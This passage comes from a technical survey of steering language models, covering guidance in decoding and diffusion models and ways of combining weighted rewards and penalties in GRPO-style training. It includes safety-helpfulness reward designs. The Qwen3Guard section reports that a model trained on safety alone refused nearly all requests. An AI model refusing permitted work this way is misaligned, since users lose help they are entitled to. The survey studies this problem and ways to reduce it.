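If P and p_neg were exact, this rule would also give the right distribution over whole texts, because P already accounts for how the text is likely to continue. But a negative prompt or an anti-expert only approximates p_neg, so the subtraction could give a negative result, which the program would have to replace with zero.

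Errors in P would also be harder to repair in text than in images. During image generation, the push gets stronger as P rises, and it acts on a partly formed image. In text, P may rise only after the program has chosen the decisive token, and the program then has to backtrack to remove it.

### Attempts to bring gradients to text

Image guidance can also use a classifier, whose gradient shows how to change each pixel value to raise or lower a score. A token's position in the vocabulary is only a label, so a program cannot adjust it slightly. Three well-known methods applied gradients to continuous quantities instead.

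PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models, 2019) adjusts a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it has computed for the text so far. Before each token, PPLM calculates how changing these numbers would affect a classifier's score and moves them a few small steps in the desired direction. It then recomputes the logits and samples a token. A KL penalty limits how far the predictions move.

COLD decoding (2022) works on a whole passage at once. It represents each position as a "soft" token, which is a full list of adjustable logits. One score for the passage combines fluency with the other goals. The method repeatedly moves all the logits along the gradient of this score and adds random noise, which is called Langevin dynamics. At the end, it replaces each soft token with a real one to which a language model assigns high probability in that position.

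MuCoLa (2022) uses the same procedure on embeddings, the shorter lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. During the search, it moves each embedding to that of a real token. Its constraints are thresholds on scores, and it raises their weights while the text fails to meet them.

Rounding a soft passage to discrete tokens can undo some of the improvement made during the search. Suppose the passage represents a mixture of "very happy" and "not sad". The first position leans slightly toward "not" and the second slightly toward "happy", so rounding each position separately produces "not happy", the opposite of what both phrases mean. COLD reduces such errors by using a language model at the end, but the rounded text can still score worse than the soft passage.

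These methods are also slow. Every update requires a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, in addition to the usual forward pass. PPLM repeats this for each token, while COLD and MuCoLa update the whole passage many times. COLD and MuCoLa also require the passage's length to be set in advance.

PPLM's KL penalty protects fluency but can also leave the output almost unsteered. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo et al., 2024) applied PPLM to a model that writes small molecules as strings of symbols. Of 1,024 strings, 1,007 were valid, but the new molecules averaged 0.45 on drug-likeness, slightly below the training data's 0.47. FUDGE, which reweights each candidate token with a classifier, reached 0.61 with 924 valid strings. Methods such as FUDGE and DExperts don't need backward passes or rounding, which probably explains why developers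 largely abandoned the gradient methods.

### Guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models make text generation more like image generation. A masked diffusion model fills in a row of blanks over several passes, using the text on both sides of each blank. Exact guidance would still require summing over all possible passages.

Schiff and colleagues avoid this sum by treating the positions as independent within each pass. The usual guidance formula then applies to each position separately, each with its own normaliser. This brings back the "not happy" problem, because the token chosen for one position cannot depend on the token chosen for another in the same pass.

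*Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses continuous time instead. Each position changes at a random moment, so two positions never change at the same instant. With 100 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 12.8 million possible changes at any moment, few enough to sum over. Guidance applies the same formula to the rates at which these changes occur. In practice, however, programs take small finite steps and may still fill several positions in one step.

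Both groups also used gradients to reduce computation. Guidance with a classifier could require millions of classifier runs per step, one for each possible change, but a gradient can estimate the effects of all the changes from one forward and one backward pass. The text still consists of real tokens, so nothing needs rounding. In tests on molecules, DNA and proteins, Nisonoff and colleagues found that samples made with the estimate were usually as good as those made with the exact calculation.

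### What theory predicts for large weights

He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, calculated the output distribution of Nisonoff and colleagues' method for a perfect network and infinitely small steps. It matches the tilted distribution exactly for a single token, but generally not for two. The error comes from the normaliser at the second token, as it does when steering an ordinary language model token by token. A diffusion model can fill either position first, so its output mixes the errors of both orders.

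A large weight also suppresses acceptable text. Guidance toward one class shifts probability away from texts it shares with other classes and toward texts found only in that class. In the single-token case, if a shared text is equally likely to come from the wanted class or from another, each extra unit of the weight γ halves its odds against a text unique to the wanted class. Strong guidance toward politeness could suppress ordinary sentences that both polite and rude people use.

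Large weights can also make the program fill the blanks too quickly. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nisonoff and colleagues' formula multiplies the filling rate by the normaliser, the sum of p_pos^γ × p_neg^(1−γ) over all tokens. In the three-token example, this factor is 2.4 at γ = 2 and about 100 at γ = 3, almost entirely because of the stray token. The program then fills many positions early, when it has little text to go on. Dividing the rate by the normaliser requires changing one line of code. With a simple sampling procedure, this change improved the mathematics results of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B at every guidance weight tested.

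Rojas and colleagues also conclude that the weight should start low and rise, because the weight used late in the process has more influence on the output. Rising weights improved their pictures and falling weights made them worse, but the researchers did not test these schedules on text.

### Which limits diffusion removes

Masked models can fill in tokens in any order, but standard ones never change a token once it is filled in. Schiff and colleagues removed this limit with a model that starts from random tokens and can replace any of them repeatedly. They compared it with a masked model and a left-to-right model on generating DNA sequences for ten species. In the table, control measures how well a classifier recognises the requested species (1 is best). Detectability measures how well another classifier separates generated from real DNA (0.5 is best, 1 is worst).

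| Model | Control, γ = 1 | Control, γ = 2 | Control, γ = 3 | Detectability, γ = 1 | Detectability, γ = 2 | Detectability, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Masked | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Re-editable | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Only the re-editable model's control kept improving as the guidance weight rose. Revision therefore seems to make strong guidance safer, but it does not prevent the loss of realism. Revision may also hurt performance more in ordinary language, which has a much larger vocabulary than DNA. On a corpus of a billion words, the re-editable model's perplexity was 31, compared with 27 for the masked model and 22 for the left-to-right one.

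No constant weight suits every prompt in diffusion models either. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested LLaDA with and without guidance on 13 kinds of writing task, using 200 prompts for each. Every task included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains a small network to choose the weight at each step, leaving LLaDA unchanged.

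### A penalty on repeated answers

Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, use a penalty to make answers differ from one another, not to avoid bad content. Their program writes ten answers to a question in parallel and returns the most common result. At each open position, it changes a token's logit to

logit − g × (number of other answers with that token in that position).

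Within each pass, the method processes the ten answers one after another, so a penalty can steer later answers away from the choices made in earlier ones. Without this, greedy decoding would produce ten identical answers. With the penalty, LLaDA-8B solved 80.4% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 70.2% for a single greedy answer and 77.1% for a vote among ten ordinary samples.

Under greedy decoding, this penalty, like any other, changes the chosen token only when it exceeds that token's lead. Under random sampling, the main experimental setting multiplied a token's odds by about 0.000007 if even one other answer had used it. This is almost a ban, so doubling the penalty's weight would usually change little.

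A diffusion model, however, can leave a position blank instead of immediately writing a poor substitute. It fills the positions with the most confident predictions first. At a penalised position, the second choice is usually less confident, so the model tends to wait until the surrounding text is clearer. In one greedy setting, only 3% of the tokens written under the penalty differed from the model's first choice.

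## How are rewards and penalties added together in training?

Most of the decoding methods add computation to every reply. Training on a weighted sum of rewards builds the compromise into the model's parameters instead. The total score of a reply is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r comes from a reward model or an automatic check and each w is its weight. A penalty enters with a minus sign, so r₊ − λr₋ is the case with two terms. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is the tilted distribution for this sum. In practice, the weight a developer writes down can differ greatly from the influence that the reward has on training.

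### Why the written weight is not the effective weight

The range of each score affects how much it influences the total, just as an explicit weight does. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains models to use software tools safely, adds an alignment score of 0 to 3 and a format score of 0 to 2, then subtracts a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to 400 tokens per turn and rises by 1 for every further 400. All three terms have a weight of 1, but a turn of 2,000 tokens loses 4 points, more than the maximum alignment score. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points and each faulty attempt to look up a safety rule loses 0.4, so four faulty attempts lose more than the safe answer earns.

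Rewards and penalties are harder to add together when they come from learned reward models, because the models' units are arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a helpfulness model built on Llama 3 70B and a safety model built on Llama 3 8B, each trained on different comparisons, so a point may not mean the same on both scales. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) maps its helpfulness score to the range from 0 to 1, which its safety score already has, so that both scores still matter.

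Rewards with equal ranges still do not have equal influence, because training depends on how much the rewards differ between replies to the same prompt. A yes-or-no reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half of the replies earn it, but 0.1 if 99% do. With 16 replies per prompt and violations in 1% of replies, 85% of the groups contain no violation, and the safety reward has no effect in those groups at any weight.

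### How group-relative training uses the sum

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes this dependence on spread explicit. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of replies, for example 4 or 16.
2. A program calculates the total score R of each reply.
3. It subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage, A = (R − mean) / std.
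4. Training makes every token of a reply more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to its size. A KL penalty usually limits the overall change.

Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The KL penalty is not divided by the group's standard deviation, so dividing the rewards by it has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by it. The rewards therefore have the most influence, relative to the KL penalty, on prompts where the replies earn nearly equal rewards. *Plan-R1* (2025), which plans a self-driving car's path as a series of tokens, warns that this scaling can distort the priorities developers set through the scale of the rewards.

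In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each reward influences the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's weighted standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The table applies this rule to two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, keeping the second reward's weight at 1.

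| Weight of the narrow reward | Correlation of the narrow reward with the advantage | Correlation of the wide reward with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

With equal written weights, the narrow reward has almost no influence. Doubling its weight nearly doubles its correlation at first, but raising the weight from 8 to 16 increases the correlation by only an eighth.

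Conflict between rewards also lowers each one's correlation with the advantage. For two rewards with equal weights and equal spreads, that correlation is 0.71 if the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, 0.87 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.50 if it is −0.5. Conflicting rewards also partly cancel, so the totals lie closer together, and dividing by their spread enlarges the remaining differences. A reply whose total is one point above the mean gets an advantage 1.7 times as large when the rewards' correlation is −0.5 as when it is 0.5.

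Ichihara and colleagues show how one reward can dominate another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the run whose spread they report, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

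### Normalising each reward first

GRPO can also assign the same advantages to replies whose total rewards differ. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two yes-or-no rewards. If the replies have totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better reply now meets both goals instead of one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which for two replies is proportional to the gap between their totals, so the size of the gap cancels out.

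GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / (std of r_k)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, it subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch of prompts and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Before this step, a reply that is better on one reward has an advantage of 0.71, and one that is better on both has 1.41. MO-GRPO had already proposed the first two steps, but not the final one. In the translation test, MO-GRPO raised Llama's accuracy to 0.66 and readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 69% of the time.

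The change also makes the advantages reflect the weights more closely. For example, one of two replies might be correct but too long, and the other short but wrong. With a weight of 1 for correctness, GRPO gives the correct reply an advantage of 0.71 whether the length weight is 0.75 or 0.25. GDPO gives it 0.18 when the length weight is 0.75 and 0.53 when it is 0.25.

GDPO does not recover every lost distinction, though. Liu and colleagues also describe three replies that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each reply totals 1, so GRPO produces no signal. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would produce one, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero.

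Tests by other groups suggest that the practical benefit is modest. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on calling software tools, and *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared them on programming. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several tests. The two tool-calling studies used different versions of the benchmark, so scores are comparable only within a row.

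| Study | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| He and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| He and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
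| Hu and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |

Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, had the best average score on all four programming models, with 28.1% on the smallest and between 36.4% and 51.5% on the other three. It adds the raw rewards as GRPO does, but divides by a number that depends only on how the rewards correlate, not on their scales. This multiplies all the advantages within a group by the same factor, so it changes how much each prompt counts in training but not the balance between the rewards.

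Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise, because when all the replies are about equally good, the differences between their scores are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with noisy reward models and made little difference in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. But when Liu and colleagues removed it from GRPO in their tool-calling test, the model never learned the required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward.

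### What happened when the weight was changed

Liu and colleagues ran one of the few systematic tests of how reward weights affect training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model from 2025, on 40,000 competition math problems for 500 steps, with 16 replies per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a reply of at most 4,000 tokens earned points equal to the length weight, which they set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They measured the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of replies over the limit on five benchmarks, including the 2024 AIME competition.

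| Length weight | GRPO: AIME correct | GRPO: AIME too long | GDPO: AIME correct | GDPO: AIME too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Halving the weight had almost no effect on length. Violations clearly increased only at 0.25, and even then they stayed below 5%. The averages over all five benchmarks changed even less. When the weight was lowered from 1 to 0.25, GDPO's average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.3% and its violations from 0.2% to 1.6%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 68.8% and its violations from 0.9% to 2.1%.

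Liu and colleagues attribute this to writing less being easier than solving harder problems, so a model can learn it much faster. When they trained a smaller model, its replies met the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps, while accuracy dipped.

The formulas suggest another reason why changing the length reward's weight can have little effect. In many groups, the long and short replies are equally correct, so the correctness reward doesn't oppose the length reward. Under GRPO, the length reward's weight then cancels out. Under GDPO, a lower weight makes each update smaller, but 500 steps are enough for these smaller updates to have their full effect. The weight matters mainly when the two rewards conflict within a group.

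### Paying one reward only if another is earned

A developer who values correctness more than length can give the length reward only when the answer is correct. The table shows the totals.

| Reply | Ordinary sum, length weight 1 | Ordinary sum, length weight 0.25 | Conditional, length weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
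| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary sum with equal weights, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one. The conditional reward removes this tie and also removes any reason to cut a wrong answer short. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole test with it:

| Length weight | GRPO: AIME correct | GRPO: AIME too long | GDPO: AIME correct | GDPO: AIME too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
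| 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

With GDPO and a weight of 1, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while violations rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so some of the gain could be due to chance, but average accuracy on the five benchmarks also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%. Average violations rose from 0.2% to 4.9%, still far below the 54.2% before training.

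Liu and colleagues conclude that the weight now works more predictably. That is true of GRPO, where violations rise with every cut in the weight. With GDPO, nearly all of the change comes as the weight falls from 1 to 0.75, where AIME violations rise from 12% to 32% and accuracy doesn't improve. Changing the form of the reward improved accuracy more than any change of weight in the ordinary sum.

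Making a reward conditional also lets developers add goals without rewarding outputs that meet those goals but are otherwise useless. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues combined the share of tests passed, a conditional length reward and a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, adding the third reward cut the error rate on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5% and left the pass rate almost unchanged. On the Taco benchmark, the error rate fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

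### Reshaping the scores before adding them

Conditions suit rewards that a reply either earns or doesn't. With graded scores, a plain sum allows an excellent score on one quality to make up for a bad score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, prevent this by transforming each score before the addition:

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

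Here r_ref is the score of an acceptable reference reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the new reply to the reference. Adding the logarithms of two such probabilities, one for each quality, gives the logarithm of their product. If judgments of the two qualities are independent for a given reply, this product is the probability that the reply is good in both respects.

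Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores relative to the references are 2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6, so both total 4.4 and the two replies get the same reward in training. Multiplying each reply's two probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the transformed sum gives the balanced reply 1.8 times as much weight as the other in the tilted distribution.

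The transformation also limits the reward for improving replies that are already good. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% makes a reply about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one. This reduces the incentive to exploit errors in the reward model, which probably can't distinguish such replies. Well below the reference, the transformed score rises almost as steeply as the raw one, so training concentrates on improving poor replies.

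A penalty weight becomes an exponent in this scheme. Doubling the weight of the first quality squares its probability, which lowers 90% to 81% but 45% to about 20%. The stronger weight therefore has much less effect on a reply that is already good in that respect.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of scores for the unsteered model's own replies. According to a separate judge model, the transformed sum improved both qualities together more than the raw sum did at every strength of the KL penalty. The raw sum usually traded one quality for the other, and its results got worse when the KL penalty was weak.

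Developers also use simpler transformations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, lowers the score of an overlong reply only if the score is positive, so a reply that the reward model already rates as bad gets no further penalty for its length.

### How laboratories combine helpfulness and safety

OpenAI multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward behind the safety training of GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025:

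reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0, and a borderline one has a score between 0 and 1. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives. The table compares the product of the two scores with their sum for four invented cases.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
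|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, dangerous | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full answer, borderline | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| General answer without dangerous detail | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores gives the dangerous answer almost as much reward as a bare refusal. If the scores are multiplied instead, both responses get little reward, and the best option is to help as far as safety allows. The product has no fixed weight λ, because a small gain in safety adds more reward to a helpful reply than to a useless one.

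Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with the new method and one with the older method of rewarding correct refusals. Human reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies and 87% of the old model's as safe, and found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. GPT-5 did similarly well against the earlier model o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

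When the new models produced unsafe text, it was usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's. However, the new method also changed the example replies the model learned from before reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore supports the method as a whole, but does not show that multiplying reward terms works better than adding them.

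In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team capped the rewards for refusals and unsafe replies. An ordinary reply receives its helpfulness score, a refusal receives that score capped at −5, and an unsafe reply receives it capped at −10. The team compared this hybrid reward with one that gave 1 point for any safe reply and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B without reasoning, in percent. Two different models judged safety, and most of the test prompts were harmful.

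| Training | Safe, first judge | Safe, second judge | Refusals | Wins on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Safety reward only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

The model trained only for safety learned to refuse nearly everything. The hybrid reward avoided this, but how much safety it gave up depends on the judge. With reasoning on, the hybrid reward also lowered the score on GPQA, a science test, from 55.9% to 51.2%. Its ceiling for refusals applies even when refusing is right, whereas OpenAI's helpfulness score gives credit for a good refusal.

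A plain sum can have a similar side effect. Hu and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and gave 1 point for each goal. On a benchmark not used in training, GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on tasks without attacks from 65% to 30%, while the rate with CorrGRPO was 60%. GRPO did not lower this rate for the smaller or the larger model in the study.

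Several recent methods reward safety and helpfulness on different prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones, which gave a better balance than a single preference score for all prompts. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), Llama trained on a safety score alone lost to its untrained version on general requests at all 15 saved checkpoints. Adding a helpfulness score on harmless and general prompts raised its win rate to 59% in one run and 53% in another, but the same addition left Qwen below its untrained version. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives the model's reasoning a different reward from its final answer, so that the model can reason about a risky request before answering safely.

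When each prompt has only one of the two rewards, the mix of prompts helps set the balance between them, as λ does. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, safety tasks make up a fixed 5% of the mix in one stage of training. These tasks include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Although this share was fixed, the model got better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones during reinforcement learning. The next stage of training reversed both trends.

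### Weights that change during training

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), a method by He and colleagues, adjusts the weights automatically during training. It is based on the observation that a model learns some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly all replies earn a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. In GRPO, this noise can cancel a small but real improvement on another reward. GDPO can make this problem worse. In one of their examples, normalisation turns differences of ±0.05 in a reward the model has already learned into ±1.41, almost as large as the ±1.73 of a real difference, and the wrong reply ranks higher.

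SAW measures how much each reward still varies relative to its mean:

CV = standard deviation / mean

w_k = CV_k / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

It recalculates these weights for every batch. With GRPO, it multiplies the raw rewards by the weights. With GDPO, it scales the weights to average 1, then multiplies the normalised rewards by them. If one reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99.

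On tool calling, SAW raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For the 3B model, accuracy rose by 0.1 points with GRPO and 1.0 points with GDPO. These gains are small, and the largest only moved GDPO from below GRPO to slightly above it. The model also learned the required format sooner with SAW.

The rule could underweight safety. If 99% of replies are safe, a yes-or-no safety reward has a CV of 0.1, while a reward that half the replies earn has a CV of 1. SAW would then give safety only 9% of the weight, although rare violations may be what the developer cares about most. He et al. allow fixed priority weights on top of the automatic ones, which could offset this. The rule also depends on a score's zero point, which is arbitrary for a learned reward model.

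Weights can apply to training losses instead of rewards. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses Direct Preference Optimization with separate preference pairs and a separate output layer for each goal. A weighted sum of the losses trains the rest of the network, which all the goals share. Here too, the effective weights change by themselves, because the loss for a pair flattens out once the model clearly favours the better reply, which reduces the influence of goals the model has already learned.

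### Dividing the reward among tokens

GRPO and GDPO apply a reply's advantage equally to all its tokens. The method of Li and colleagues, which uses the contrast from guidance to divide the credit, calculates for each token position t

d_t = KL(p_pos‖p_neg),

where p_pos and p_neg are the predictions under the ordinary prompt and under the one that asks for a wrong answer. The program ranks the positions within the reply by d_t, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and multiplies the reply's advantage by this rank. If the advantage is 1.4, the token in the middle of the ranking gets 0.7 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1.26.

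Li and colleagues use ranks because the raw divergences vary enormously. The first token of a reply often has a very large divergence and would otherwise receive most of the credit. Ranking also removes the need for a guidance weight, since multiplying every divergence by the same positive weight leaves their order unchanged.

The divergence measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two prompts at a position, but not whether the token there was a good choice. The score of the whole reply still determines the sign of the update. If a correct calculation appears in a reply with a wrong final answer, training makes that calculation less likely, and a high rank increases its share of the penalty.

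## Which compromises can a weighted sum reach?

Methods such as GDPO bring a reward's influence on training closer to its written weight. Some compromises might still be out of reach for every choice of weights. The proof of this mostly does not apply to language models, because they sample their replies at random, though several papers treat the limit as proven. But a weighted sum depends on a model's average rewards, so a model that alternates between extremes can score higher than one that is always moderate.

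### The Pareto front

Suppose each trained model has an average score on every objective. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. If one model on the front scores higher than another on one objective, it scores lower on at least one other objective.

With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each model is a point on a chart with one objective on each axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outward until it touches only the last attainable points. If the Pareto front has a hollow, the line passes the hollow before it has passed the bulges on both sides, so the maximum is never in the hollow. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this argument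 in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* to conclude that fixed weights "provably" miss part of the front.

Three policies, or ways of answering, show how a weighted sum can miss a compromise on the Pareto front. The helpful policy scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, the cautious one scores 0 and 1, and the moderate one scores 0.4 on both in every reply. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the moderate policy never has the highest sum. If it scored 0.6 on both, it would have the highest sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

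### What a coin toss changes

A model that samples its replies can follow the helpful policy half the time and the cautious policy the other half. Its averages are then 0.5 and 0.5, which dominate the moderate policy. Mixing any two policies gives averages on the straight line between them, so the set of attainable averages is convex, and each point on the front maximises the weighted sum for some set of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, and gives a counterexample for policies that may not. Even with greedy decoding, a model can approximate a mixture by being helpful on some prompts and cautious on others.

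A network of limited size may be unable to represent every mixture, so Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, call a front without hollows an idealisation for any single network. Lu and colleagues also note that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a complicated way. This complexity can stop training from finding the best policy, but it does not create a hollow in the front.

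Their experiments fit this reading. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. With GRPO and fixed weights, doubling the weight on accuracy from 0.25 to 0.5, at the expense of the other two goals, left accuracy almost unchanged (83.7% and 83.2%) and lengthened the answers from 650 to 701 tokens. A method that changed the ratios between the weights during training beat three fixed settings on all three objectives. A model that is better on every objective also has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights. Leaving the KL penalty aside, training with fixed weights had therefore not maximised the weighted sums. The gain is evidence that such training is inefficient, not that weighted sums exclude good compromises.

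A more practical drawback of the coin toss is that no user receives the average. Half the replies are as harmful as possible and the other half are useless. *gTLO* (2022), which is about reinforcement learning in general, distinguishes scoring the average outcome from averaging the scores of individual outcomes. The two are equal for a weighted sum but can differ for other formulas. If the score is the lower of the two qualities, the coin toss's average outcome scores 0.5, but each of its replies scores 0, while every reply from the moderate policy scores 0.4.

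A developer who prefers moderate replies therefore has to change how training scores each reply. Multiplying the two qualities, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, gives a moderate reply a score of 0.16 and both extremes a score of 0.

### Why the result can jump between extremes

At equal weights, every mixture of the helpful and cautious policies has the same weighted sum, 0.5, so the weights do not determine the mixture. With a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness, the best policy is always helpful, and with 0.49 it is always cautious. Qiu and colleagues describe such weighted sums as less controllable, even though they can reach the whole front.

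The KL penalty removes the tie by giving each set of weights a single best policy, the tilted distribution. This policy changes gradually as the weights change. The table shows how often the steered model gives the helpful reply if the reference model gives all three replies equally often.

| Weight on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31% | 11% | 0.005% |
| 0.45 | 33% | 23% | 0.7% |
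| 0.5 | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 79% | 99.99% |

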